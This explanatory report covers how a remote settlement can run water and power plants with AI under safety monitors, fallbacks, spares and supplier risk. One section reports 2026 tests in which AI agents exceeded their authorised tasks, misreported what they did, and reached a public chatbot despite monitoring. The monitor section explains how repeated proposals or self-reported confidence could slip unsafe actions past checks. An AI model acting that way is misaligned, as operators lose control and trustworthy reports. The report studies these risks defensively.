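### The same error at every site

Suppose a storm presents each of the 20 sites with one difficult decision, and the AI has a 3% chance of choosing a harmful action. On average, 0.6 sites suffer harm, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more sites fail together is less than one in a billion. If all the sites run the same model and it fails under the same conditions everywhere, the chance that all 20 fail together is 3%. The operations centre can cope with trouble in one village, but not in all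 20 at once.

Running a second copy of the model as a check gives little protection because both copies may make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It also notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared faults. At the settlement, a thermostat with its own temperature probe would be a better check on the AI than another language model reading the same data.

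The operations centre can also limit how many villages a bad update reaches. It could install a new version at two sites and leave it there through several cold spells before installing it at the other 18. A trial in July would provide little evidence of how the new version handles ice on the sensors. The fixed automation may also run the same program at every site, so it too can fail everywhere, but its program is short enough for an engineer to read in full and test every branch.

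### Agents that exceed their authority

In several tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their testers had authorised. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it had judged to be out of scope during simulated cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

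OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it did so because internal tests showed the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions. This trade-off is a problem for repair work, where persistence is valuable.

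None of these tests involved a pump or a generator, so they cannot show how often an agent would exceed its authority in a water plant. Still, they are good reason not to rely on written instructions to limit an agent. OpenAI has added controls outside the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

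The settlement's separate controller should accept only the commands on the agreed list. If the AI must not change the disinfectant dose, the AI's connection should have no command for changing it. The AI also shouldn't be able to rewrite the controller's program. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks such changes, and the operator can keep the key.

An alarm is a much weaker protection than a limit. Mint describes a separate incident in September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A similar delay at the settlement would use up most of the four hours before its water mains begin to freeze.

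### Why switching off may be unsafe

Stopping the machine when a detector finds a failure works for a saw or a conveyor belt, but a water plant in deep cold starts cooling towards the point of damage as soon as its heating stops.

If the plant cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature, its temperature after t hours without heat is

T(t) = Tₒ + (T₀ − Tₒ)e^(−t/τ),

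where T₀ is the starting temperature, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature and τ is the time constant. After one time constant, 37% of the original temperature difference remains. Setting T(t) to 0°C gives the time until the plant begins to freeze:

t = τ ln((T₀ − Tₒ) / (0 − Tₒ)).

The settlement's plant has a time constant of 40 hours. If it starts at 15°C and the air outside is at −30°C, it reaches freezing point in 40 × ln(45/30), or about 16 hours. At −45°C it takes about 11.5 hours. By the time specialists arrived two days later, the plant would be at about −16°C if it went on cooling in the same way. (Water releases heat as it freezes, so the real temperature would fall more slowly, but the pipes might already have burst.)

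The formula treats the whole building as one block at a single temperature. A pipe beside an outside wall will freeze earlier, and the mains have only four hours because they hold less heat and run outside the building.

Engineers call equipment fail-safe if it can simply stop when something goes wrong, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. The settlement needs both. The boiler's cut-out must stop a dangerous boiler in any weather, but the plant as a whole must keep producing heat, so it needs a second heat source with its own cut-out and controls.

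The second heat source can be smaller than the boiler. With half the heat that normally holds the plant at 15°C, the plant would take about 44 hours to reach freezing point. That is more than a day longer than with no heat, but the owner would still lose the plant if the specialists took two days. With two-thirds of the normal heat, the plant would settle at exactly 0°C, and with 78% it would settle at 5°C.

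### Runtime assurance

If the plant cannot stop when the AI fails, something simpler has to run it. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a safety filter that sits between the main controller and the plant, monitors the plant, and intervenes when necessary.

The best-known version is the Simplex design. Crenshaw (2008) connects it with a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's argument that reliability depends more on a simple, reliable core than on a variety of components.

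A Simplex system repeats the same steps in every control period:

1. The advanced controller, here the AI, reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. An independent monitor predicts what will happen to the plant during the next period if the action goes ahead.
3. The monitor checks that the plant would stay within its limits, and that the simple controller could still keep it there afterwards.
4. If both checks succeed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

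Suppose the settlement's water plant must never fall below 5°C. The AI proposes leaving the boiler off for an hour so that the generator can charge the battery. The simple controller is a thermostat that starts a backup heater, which needs half an hour to warm up. The monitor must therefore calculate the plant's temperature after an hour and a half without heat. Suppose the air outside is at −30°C. If the plant is now at 7°C, it would cool to about 5.6°C, so the monitor allows the action. If the plant is at 6°C, it would cool to about 4.7°C, so the thermostat takes over immediately.

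The monitor would switch at about 6.3°C, above the 5°C limit, because the plant would keep cooling while the heater warmed up. On an ordinary day, when the plant is at 15°C, the monitor would not interfere with the AI's heating decisions.

The thermostat can't save fuel or forecast demand, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex does not require the two controllers to have equivalent functions.

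### A test on a simulated microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues tested the design on a simulated power system much like the settlement's, with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator (*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, 2022). A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter. The simple controller was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

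The monitor uses a function h of the system's state. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in which h is positive. The monitor switches to the simple controller if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0,

where ĥ is the predicted value of h after one more step under the proposed action, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. It also switches if any reading could leave its permitted range during the step.

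Damare and colleagues then replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the simple controller about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have left its 3% tolerance. A monitor must switch while the system can still recover, but switching much earlier would waste the AI's abilities. Falling back added little delay, as the simple controller took 102 to 116 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 to 81 for the neural network.

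The neural network ran on an off-campus computer, and its commands arrived one step late because the round trip took 4.3 milliseconds and each step lasted 3.2. A satellite link is much slower, so an AI that controls voltage at the settlement would have to run in the power station.

These results come from ten-second runs in a simulator. The test with the bad controller used only the solar panels, connected to a larger grid that the settlement doesn't have. The battery didn't switch between charging and discharging in any run. The safety proof also depends on equations that describe the equipment accurately, so somebody would have to correct them after any repair that changed how the plant behaves.

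A village utility may be unable to produce a formal proof of this kind, but checks during operation can partly substitute for it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that such checks can remove the need to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Their case studies involved groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, so applying the method to a village boiler would take new work.

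A filter can also intervene without switching controllers, by adjusting the AI's command just enough to make it safe, for example by raising the heat from 20% to 60%. This suits a heater with variable output better than a pump that is either on or off. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that such filters can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth control. They instead keep several simple controllers and switch safely between them, a method they developed for mobile robots.

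### What the monitor can miss

Runtime assurance is attractive partly because its safety argument doesn't depend on the AI. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that, under strict conditions, an owner can replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. This would save a remote utility a great deal of work, because AI models change far more often than pumps do. The paper is a mathematical draft without experiments.

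The AI must be able to reach the equipment only through the monitor. The monitor must also keep its checks equally strict when the AI reports high confidence, since a faulty AI could otherwise approve its own actions.

Repeated attempts are a less obvious problem. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the AI submits another one each time the monitor refuses. If the tests are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is

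1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

after k attempts, or 40% after ten and 92% after 50. The AI needs no harmful intent for this to happen, because many agents try again when something fails. Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of safe actions from the plant's condition, without testing proposals one at a time. The settlement's list of actions authorised in advance does this in a simple form.

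No monitor can make up for missing information, however. Take the generator that has tripped on low oil pressure, where a restart is safe only if the sensor is wrong. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows the restart when it is unsafe, β the chance that it refuses when the restart is safe, and δ a measure of how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

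α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are the same in both situations, δ is zero. A monitor that allows only 1% of the unsafe restarts must then refuse at least 99% of the safe ones. A better AI model using the same readings would not change this, but an operator with a dipstick could tell the two situations apart in a minute.

When the readings are uncertain, the monitor can allow only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with them. If the water plant's thermometer may be wrong by 1°C, the monitor should switch to the thermostat at a reading of 7.3°C instead of 6.3°C. A poor sensor then makes the AI somewhat less useful to the settlement but doesn't make the plant less safe.

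A monitor can calculate whether the plant will stay above 5°C, but not whether a new maintenance schedule is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns changes to cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes runtime shields, which usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, from judgments about whether a proposed change is a mistake, which remain probabilistic. Decisions that require this kind of judgment should stay with a person who has time to think about them.

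The proof by Wan and colleagues also assumes a single monitor. If the settlement's power station and water plant each have a monitor, one of the two monitors has to enforce the agreed limit on the total electrical load.

### The order of retreat

Simplex has two controllers, but a village can have more options between full AI control and shutting the plant down. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. The table shows one possible set of options for the settlement.

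| Level | Who decides | Go down a level when | Return to the level above when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI action | The AI, within its operating limits | The monitor blocks two actions in a day, or a remedy fails | Already at the top |
| AI advice | The operator, using the AI's suggestions | Sensors disagree, the advice is wrong twice in a week, or nobody answers in ten minutes | A specialist has found the cause, and the AI's suggestions have been right for a week |
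| Fixed automation | PLCs and thermostats | A PLC fails, or the temperature falls for 30 minutes with the heating on | The AI is responding, the sensors agree, and somebody is available to judge its advice |
| Local manual control | The operator, at the machines | The operator cannot hold the temperature, or has to rest with nobody to take over | The PLC has passed a test and run for an hour with the operator present |
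| Reduced service | The operator, under a written plan | Already at the bottom | Heat and power have been sufficient for 24 hours |

The plant can skip levels. If the AI stops responding, it cannot give advice either, so control goes directly to fixed automation. If a PLC fails while the operator is ill and the helper is away, nobody can take manual control. A separate timer and a few relays should then be able to cut power to less important buildings and keep the heat, the circulation pump and the communications equipment running.

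Even when the AI only advises and a person decides, a wrong suggestion can mislead a new operator. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for industrial language models, offers one way to screen suggestions. An independent evaluator decides whether a proposed action is eligible and names the first check it failed. *ADMITBench* describes itself as an evaluation instrument, not a certified protection layer for a plant, so the settlement could use the idea to filter advice but not to protect its boiler.

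Manual control requires an operator who is both in practice and rested. One operator and a part-time helper can't easily tend a boiler around the clock for the two days until specialists arrive, so they might have to reduce service on the first night, while the operator is still managing well. They could heat the water plant to 5°C instead of 15°C, open one warm building for everybody, and cut power to the workshops.

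### Returning control to the AI

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional Simplex design the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, and that researchers had done relatively little work on switching back. If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the danger passes, the AI may repeat the mistake, and control could keep switching between the two. If this makes a pump start and stop every few minutes, the pump will soon wear out.

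Damare and colleagues return control only when the system has a margin. Roughly, h must be at least m control steps from zero at its present rate of change, and the readings must be far enough inside their limits to stay there for m steps. They chose this rule to avoid frequent switching rather than to guarantee safety, since the monitor would catch another bad action.

The settlement can use a similar rule when the monitor has blocked one risky heating decision. After a wrong diagnosis or an attempt to exceed its authority, the AI should not regain control until a person has found the cause. Meanwhile, it can run in shadow mode, recording what it would have done without being able to act. A specialist can compare a week of these records with what the plant needed to help decide whether to return control, though the comparison may hold only for that week's weather.

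The switch to fixed automation should be automatic, but returning to AI control after a serious failure should require a person's agreement. A false alarm will sometimes leave the plant on fixed automation for several days. This may use more fuel, but villages ran on fixed automation before they had AI.

### Where rollback cannot work

Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, works well for software. An operator can reinstall last month's model, restore the old set points or reload a PLC program from a saved copy. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to power companies, recommends in POWER that operators routinely save known-safe system conditions so they can restore them after an attack. The settlement should keep its copies on site in case it can't reach its suppliers.

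A plant can take many hours to recover from an AI error, even after an operator corrects the settings. Suppose the AI wrongly turns off a water plant's heating for ten hours at −30°C, and the plant cools from 15°C to 5°C. The operator can correct the setting in seconds, but if the boiler can produce only 20% more heat than it takes to hold 15°C in that weather, the plant will need about 30 hours to warm up again. A second fault during those hours would leave much less time before the plant freezes.

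Other actions can't be undone. Nobody can recover fuel that a generator has burned, and reinstalling the model won't repair a wrecked engine or a burst pipe. If the AI has drained the water mains in deep cold, the water could freeze as the mains are refilled.

A software rollback can make things worse. If a mechanic has installed a different pump since the settings were last saved, the old settings may run it at the wrong speed. A slow drift may have begun months before anyone noticed, so the most recent copies could contain the same fault. The operator also needs to know what the AI changed. The AI's own account may be incomplete, so the PLC should log every command it receives, and the AI should not be able to edit that log.

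Any protection against an action that people cannot undo has to come before the action. Sometimes the operator can make the action smaller, such as by draining one branch of the mains and checking the result before draining the rest. Sometimes the operator can wait, because the plant has 16 hours even if the mains have only four. If neither is possible, as with restarting an engine that may have no oil, the AI should not have access to the command.

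## Getting repairs done when specialists are days away

When a machine is physically broken, somebody has to reach the plant with the right parts and tools, and in a remote settlement the journey often takes far longer than the repair. An AI system can shorten some of the steps in getting the machine working again, but usually not the journey.

### Where the hours go

An outage has five steps: detecting the fault, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, getting people and parts to the site, and doing the physical work. Engineers summarise the result as availability, the share of time for which a service runs:

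availability = running time between failures / (running time between failures + repair time)

Repair time here includes all five steps. Suppose the example settlement's water treatment unit runs for an average of 2,000 hours between breakdowns. The plant's heating stays on throughout, so nothing freezes. The first three steps take 20 hours, mostly waiting for a distant specialist to diagnose the fault. Travel and parts take 72 hours, and the work itself takes eight. These figures are invented, like the others for the settlement.

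| Arrangement | First three steps | Travel and parts | Work | Availability | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 20 hours | 72 hours | 8 hours | 95.2% | 417 hours |
| AI diagnosis | 2 hours | 72 hours | 8 hours | 96.1% | 345 hours |
| Local spares and a local worker | 20 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 98.4% | 138 hours |
| Both | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 99.3% | 61 hours |

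AI diagnosis alone raises availability by less than one percentage point, because the settlement still waits three days for the part. Local spares and a local worker raise it by more than three points. The AI saves 70 to 80 hours of outage a year with or without them, but that is more than half of the outage that remains once parts are stocked locally. A village that can afford only one should buy the spares first.

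An AI system would help more if it gave enough warning for the specialist to travel while the unit was still running. If it did this for half of the breakdowns, each of those outages would last only eight hours, and availability would reach 97.4%. But damage from lightning comes without warning. False alarms are also a problem: if only one alarm in ten is real, nine flights in ten are wasted unless the local operator inspects the machine first.

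Ordinary maintenance does about as well. If regular cleaning and oil changes doubled the running time between breakdowns, availability would be 97.6% without AI or faster repairs.

### When nobody reports the fault

Detection matters more where equipment can stay broken for months without anyone reporting it. Nagel, Beach and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery*, put sensors on 181 handpumps in Rwanda and compared three ways of maintaining them over seven months. Only the crew in the third group could see the sensor data.

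| Maintenance | Median time to repair | Pumps working, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs after complaints or chance inspections | 152 days | 68% |
| Regular rounds by a travelling technician | 57 days | 73% |
| Crew sent out when a sensor shows a fault | 21 days | 91% |

The cost per working pump was roughly the same in all three groups. Cohen (2016), in *GSM-enabled sensors for monitoring handpumps to improve water services in Rwanda*, gives one reason the alerts helped so much. Villagers often did not report a broken pump because they felt that the foreigners who had installed it were responsible for it. The sensors, which cost $500 each and were expected to last two years, also broke down. Moisture and the pumps' moving parts damaged some, and the batteries performed poorly.

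The trial combined alerts with a crew ready to act on them, so it doesn't show the effect of alerts alone. Even with both, the median repair took three weeks. At the settlement, 600 people notice within hours when the taps run dry, so a sensor that reports a complete breakdown would save much less time there.

Faster repair may also help pay for itself. *From Rights to Results* (2014) reports that a trial in Kyuso, Kenya, cut handpump downtime from 27 days to under three. Revenue collection rose fivefold, and four in five users were willing to pay in advance after the trial.

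Zhai, Parker and colleagues, in *Keep the Water Flowing*, are more doubtful about collecting data. They fitted a scheduling model to 47,240 records of whether water points in Malawi, Ethiopia and the Central African Republic were working. In the model, adding preventive maintenance to each visit cut downtime by an average of 41% (range 7% to 62%). They advise organisations with little money to buy better parts and hire more mechanics before gathering more information. In their simulations, regular rounds worked better than chasing reported faults when many pumps needed repair, even with good information.

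These savings come from a model that assumes every pump works perfectly after a visit, which probably overstates the benefit of preventive maintenance. Still, the advice is compatible with the Rwandan result. An alert saves time only if a mechanic is free to respond, so in a region where mechanics are already fully booked, alerts will mainly add to the list of known faults.

### How many spares to keep

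The number of spares a site needs depends on how often the part fails and how long a replacement takes to arrive. If failures are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly k failures during one resupply period follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

Here m is the average number of failures in that period. Suppose the settlement's raw-water pump, which handles a lot of silt, fails twice a year, and an ordinary order takes three months to arrive. Then m is 0.5, and the chances of zero, one and two failures before the order arrives are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%.

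With no spare pump, the settlement runs short in 39% of resupply periods. Keeping one spare reduces this to 9%, since the pump would have to fail at least twice before the next delivery, and keeping two reduces it to 1.4%. When the settlement runs short, it has to pay for an emergency delivery by air, which takes 72 hours if a supplier has the pump in stock.

If winter ice stops the barges and resupply takes six months, m doubles to 1. One spare is then too few in 26% of periods and two are too few in 8%, so the settlement needs a third to bring the risk down to 2%.

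Sites can share spares if they use the same pump. Keeping two spares at each of 20 sites would mean buying 40 pumps. A common store of 18 would have less than a 1% chance of running out in three months, but every pump would be a flight away. A sensible compromise is to keep one spare at each site and a few more at the airport the specialists fly from. In Alaska, the travelling specialists already keep a stock of emergency repair equipment to lend to communities, according to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Remote Maintenance Worker Program*.

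The formula is too optimistic when failures have a common cause. A spring flood can send silt through all 20 pumps in the same week, and other villages may then need the same part.

### Backup machines

Availability is the same for one 100-hour outage as for a hundred one-hour outages. The water mains begin to freeze after four hours, so even the best repair time in the table is far too long for them. Equipment that cannot wait for a repair needs a second machine already in place.

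If each of n machines can carry the whole load and has availability A, and they fail independently, the availability of the group is

1 − (1 − A)ⁿ.

If two treatment units each worked 95.2% of the time, at least one would be working 99.8% of the time, which is better than one unit with both AI diagnosis and local spares. With four such units, all four would be down at the same time for less than three minutes a year.

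Akiak, an Alaskan village of about 450 people, had four generators. The main one failed on 22 September 2025, and none of the other three worked. Alaska Public Media's *Akiak's hopes of restoring power see further delays as cold sets in* (2025) reports that the Alaska Energy Authority, a state-owned corporation, blamed "little to no preventative, scheduled maintenance". Dozens of homes ran their own generators, at a fuel cost of about $70 a day. The village got its municipal power back after 43 days, according to Alaska Public Media's *After 43 days, Akiak restores municipal power for its residents* (2025).

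The formula failed because neglect had disabled all the backups. Better fault detection would probably not have helped much, because people had known about the problem for 16 months before the long outage. KYUK's *Power restored in Akiak after 5-day outage* (2024) reported in May 2024 that the village depended on a single working generator, with two others out of service. A shortage of working machines also makes itself worse, because nobody can stop the last generator for an oil change without cutting off the power.

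A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump develops a fault once every two years on average. If somebody tests it once a year, it will be unusable about 21% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 2%. A PLC can run the tests and an AI system can compare the results from month to month, but somebody still has to repair the pump when it fails.

Standardised equipment makes it easier to borrow a replacement. Mertarvik, another Alaskan village, was without power for two weeks in September 2025. Alaska Public Media's *Akiak enters second week without power, Mertarvik restores power after 2-week outage* (2025) reports that the outage ended when the energy authority lent the village an engine that fitted its generator. During the outage, smaller generators powered the water plant, school and clinic, with enough capacity left over to supply the village's elders. In Akiak,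 the mechanic was still in Bethel, the regional hub, waiting for parts.

But identical machines can share a defect. An Alaskan utility's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) reports that the manufacturer fitted new converters to both of the utility's wind turbines. Two weeks after the project ended, wiring faults stopped both. They were not fully working again until February 2025 because repair staff and parts took time to arrive. Testing the upgrade on one turbine first, as is often done with software updates, might have kept the other in service.

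### Who does the work

Regions with few skilled staff pair a resident who can do simple jobs with specialists who travel. Alaska does this for water systems through its Remote Maintenance Workers. For village power stations, the Alaska Energy Authority's *Circuit Rider* program offers remote monitoring and troubleshooting, training and minor repairs, but leaves routine maintenance to each utility.

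Many villages fall short on routine maintenance. All 172 communities that the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation scored in 2025 had a written plan for preventive maintenance of their water systems, but only 41% followed it on schedule and sent in the records to prove it. The Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium (2025) reports that in the Alaska Rural Utility Collaborative, customers' payments and local support also contribute to a reserve fund. The reserve matters because a village may know which part it needs but be unable to pay for it.

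The State of Alaska's *Electrical Emergencies Program* (2026) puts the cost of helping two villages, Mertarvik and Akiak, at about $150,870, including $60,000 for a replacement generator. This used up nearly two-thirds of the $234,500 that lawmakers had provided for such emergencies in 2025.

The Alaska Energy Authority's 2025 call for contractors, *IDIQ AEA Electrical Emergency Assistance*, requires a first response within 24 hours and power restored within 24 to 48 hours. Contractors may not meet these times in practice. The contract also covers only the repairs needed to restore power, so a village could have electricity again while its backup generators remained broken.

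Under mutual aid, utilities lend each other staff and equipment in an emergency. This works best when help is already nearby. After ice storms cut the power to Napaskiak, Alaska, in December 2025, contractors already working in another village, Kipnuk, came to make the repairs. KYUK's *Power restored to Napaskiak, community remains without water* (2025) reports that the power was back after four days but the water was still out. But crews are limited, and *A Rough Start to the New Year* (Stamm, 2026) reports that an Alaskan village electric cooperative left one school on its own generator for nearly a month while its few line crews handled more urgent work.

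Australia's Northern Territory relies more on people who live on site. The utility Power and Water supports 140 contract workers in the remote communities it serves. Its *Remote essential service operators* explains that local councils, private contractors or Aboriginal bodies employ the operators, while the utility directs their work. The operators test the water, service the diesel generators and read the meters.

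*Remote Access to Essential Services*, from the Northern Territory's Legislative Assembly, gives a target of no more than 496 minutes without power per customer per year, or 99.9% availability. In the second half of 2020, customers averaged 219 minutes without power, slightly better than the target for that period. Most of the outages listed for Arnhem Land lasted less than an hour.

The member who had asked the question described outages there that often lasted for days, though he was referring to telephone service as well as power. The government's list also has gaps, including two communities with no data because a mine supplies their electricity. The territory's communities don't face deep cold, and a single publicly funded utility supports them all. The figures therefore can't show how much of the good record is due to the resident workers, but they show that remote power supplies can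 be very reliable without AI making the repair decisions.

### Guiding someone else's hands

A specialist can sometimes help by telephone and avoid the trip altogether. When the well pump failed in Russian Mission, Alaska, in February 2025, Remote Maintenance Worker Allan Paukan found the problem remotely and got raw water flowing before he arrived. He then helped the local operators restart the distribution loops. Stamm describes the same arrangement in village power stations, where a plant operator does the work and a technician elsewhere helps find the fault.

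Remote guidance works less well when the person on site can't recognize what is wrong. In Chalkyitsik, where no water was reaching the treatment plant, the specialist who flew in found heating cables wired incorrectly and circulation loops badly installed. A local operator who had never seen a correct installation might have described both as normal. Alaska Public Media's *Akiak residents say weeks without power have ruined frozen food stores* (2024) reports that the energy authority had sent technicians to Akiak and given remote help before the long outage that summer. The authority's chief operating officer called the results "intermittent bandaids".

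These are individual cases, several of them reported by the agencies that gave the help. No published trial appears to measure how well untrained people repair a village power station or water plant with guidance from an AI system, or even from a specialist.

An AI guide could answer at once during a storm, when the specialists' phone lines are busy, and it could run on a computer in the plant if the link was down. It should ask for one observation at a time, such as a photograph of the pump's nameplate or a pressure reading, and say what result to expect before the operator goes on. If the result is different, the operator should stop, because the diagnosis is probably wrong.

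A useful trial would be cheap to run. Twenty part-time helpers could try to repair the same planted faults on a training rig, some with a manual, some with a specialist on the phone and some with an AI guide. The trainer would record how long each repair took, whether it worked, and how many unsafe steps the helper attempted. Unsafe steps matter most, because even a guide that is fast and usually right could get someone killed.

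### Making equipment safe to touch

Before anybody opens a pump or an electrical cabinet, they have to isolate it, which means cutting it off from every source of energy and making sure that it stays cut off. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Identify everything that could power or move the machine.
2. Stop the machine and open the isolating switches.
3. Lock the switches open. The person doing the work keeps the key.
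4. Release stored energy, such as water pressure, hot fluid or the charge in a capacitor.
5. Test for voltage, and check the tester on a known live source before and after.

The first step is harder than it looks at the example settlement's power station, because stopping the diesel generators leaves the battery connected and the solar panels produce voltage whenever light falls on them. Household generators can also feed electricity back into lines that a worker believes are dead. About half the homes in Akiak ran their own generators during the outage in May 2024, and KYUK reports that residents had to turn them off before the village could fully restore power.

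People doing repairs must not rely on an AI system to confirm that a circuit is safe. The SCADA screen may show a pump as off because the PLC sent a stop command, even though a switch has stuck closed and is still supplying power. The AI could also start the pump remotely while someone has a hand in it. The lock therefore has to hold the pump's power circuit physically open, so that neither the AI nor the operations centre can restart it.

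In a guided repair, the part-time helper could, with some training, clean a filter or change a pump on a locked-off circuit. Anything that requires testing live conductors should wait for a person qualified to do it, even if the AI reports the fault with high confidence and waiting leaves the settlement without water for another day.

### Drones and robots

In 2026, drones and robots are mainly useful for inspecting equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen describe flying, crawling and underwater machines that inspect power lines, pipes and undersea structures, often in places dangerous for people. econext lists drones with laser scanners as commercially ready for finding damaged towers or trees too close to a line. Neither source reports how much faster a utility restored service with them.

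After an ice storm, the settlement's operator could fly a drone along the power line to find a broken pole without crossing thin ice on a snowmobile. This would speed up diagnosis, and photographs would help the repair crew pack the right parts. A crew would still have to fix the line, and high wind or severe cold might ground the drone when it was most needed.

Handling things is much harder for a robot. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of turning a valve, which seems trivial to a person but remains a significant challenge for a robot because of its surroundings, its sensors and its own body. A village that wants to turn a valve remotely would do better to fit a motor to it. On Christmas Day 2024, Paukan travelled to Pitka's Point and helped the operator diagnose a faulty valve and bypass it by hand before the well system froze. A robot would have had to find the valve, recognise that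 it was faulty and improvise a way round it.

### The last spare

A repair based on a wrong diagnosis can destroy a part that the settlement cannot replace quickly. Suppose the raw-water pump stops and the AI is 90% sure that the pump has worn out. The other possibility is that a torn intake screen is letting in gravel, which would wreck a new pump too. Pulling up the screen to check takes an hour and reveals eight out of ten tears.

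If only one spare is left, the operator should look at the screen before fitting it. Fitting the spare immediately carries a 10% chance of a 72-hour wait for another, an average delay of 7.2 hours. Looking first takes an hour but cuts the chance of that wait to 2%, so the average delay is about 2.4 hours.

With a second spare on the shelf, a mistake adds only eight hours of work. Fitting the pump immediately then loses 0.8 hours on average, compared with about 1.2 for looking first. The operator should rely less on the AI's diagnosis when few spares are left, even though the diagnosis is just as good.

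Wrong diagnoses also use up spare parts faster than failures alone would. If one replacement in ten destroys the new pump, the chance of needing more than one spare in three months rises from 9% to 12%. The settlement should base its stock on how many parts it uses, including wasted ones.

The AI therefore needs an accurate count of the spares, and its operating limits should be stricter for the last one. Before the operator fits that last spare, somebody should confirm the diagnosis with a physical check and, if there is time, with a specialist. The operator should also keep the old pump until the new one has run for a day, because the old pump may still work if the diagnosis was wrong.

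## How outside suppliers fail in a crisis

The settlement can't keep a spare satellite or cloud data centre the way it can keep a spare pump. A remote AI system depends on both, and on other companies that the local operator may never have heard of. Most of the time they all work, but several may fail in the same week, which may be when the settlement most needs help.

### What one decision needs from outside

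In the hypothetical settlement, the flow in the water main has been falling for six hours. An AI agent has to decide whether the circulation pump is wearing out or a valve has partly closed. The pump, the valve and the operator are within a short walk of each other, but the agent's model is too large for the plant's computer, so it runs in a distant data centre. The table traces the decision to the data centre and back.

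| Step | Outside supplier | What happens if the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's computer sends its readings | Satellite operator | The AI receives nothing |
| It looks up the network address of the AI service | Provider of DNS, the internet's address directory | The computer can't find a service that is running normally |
| It proves which site it is | Identity server | The service rejects the site |
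| Software collects last winter's readings for comparison | Cloud region, a group of data centres in one area | The AI has no history to work from |
| The model chooses a remedy | Model provider | There is no decision |
| The reply returns to the plant | Satellite operator | The decision exists, but nobody in the settlement can see it |
| The pump's controller accepts the command | Equipment maker and its licence server | The pump doesn't start |

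The site needs some of these suppliers for every decision and others only occasionally. For example, a controller that checks its licence once a month may run for weeks after the licence server has failed, then stop when nothing else is wrong. The operator would have little reason to suspect the licence.

Suppliers also depend on each other. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 disrupted the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services to Microsoft 365. A customer who bought AI from one company and email from another might have thought of them as separate risks.

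### Why 105 hours a year is misleading

Suppose the satellite link works 99.5% of the time, the cloud region 99.8% and the model provider 99.5%. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are working at a given moment is

0.995 × 0.998 × 0.995 = 0.988.

The AI is therefore unavailable for about 1.2% of the year, or 105 hours. If it also depends on an identity server and a licence server that each work 99.9% of the time, this rises to 122 hours.

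The settlement could cope with 105 hours of outages if they came an hour at a time in summer, but many will probably come during storms. Suppose the settlement has 120 hours of severe storms a year, and 36 of the satellite link's 44 lost hours fall in those storms because of snow on the dish, wind and power cuts. The link then works only 70% of the time in a storm and 99.9% of the time otherwise. If half of the faults that need the AI also happen in storms, the link will be down for 15% of all faults that need the AI, compared with the 0.5% suggested by the yearly average.

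A second satellite link helps much less if the same storms disable both dishes. Two links that each work 99.5% of the time would be down together for 13 minutes a year if they failed independently, but for about 36 hours a year if the same storms disabled both.

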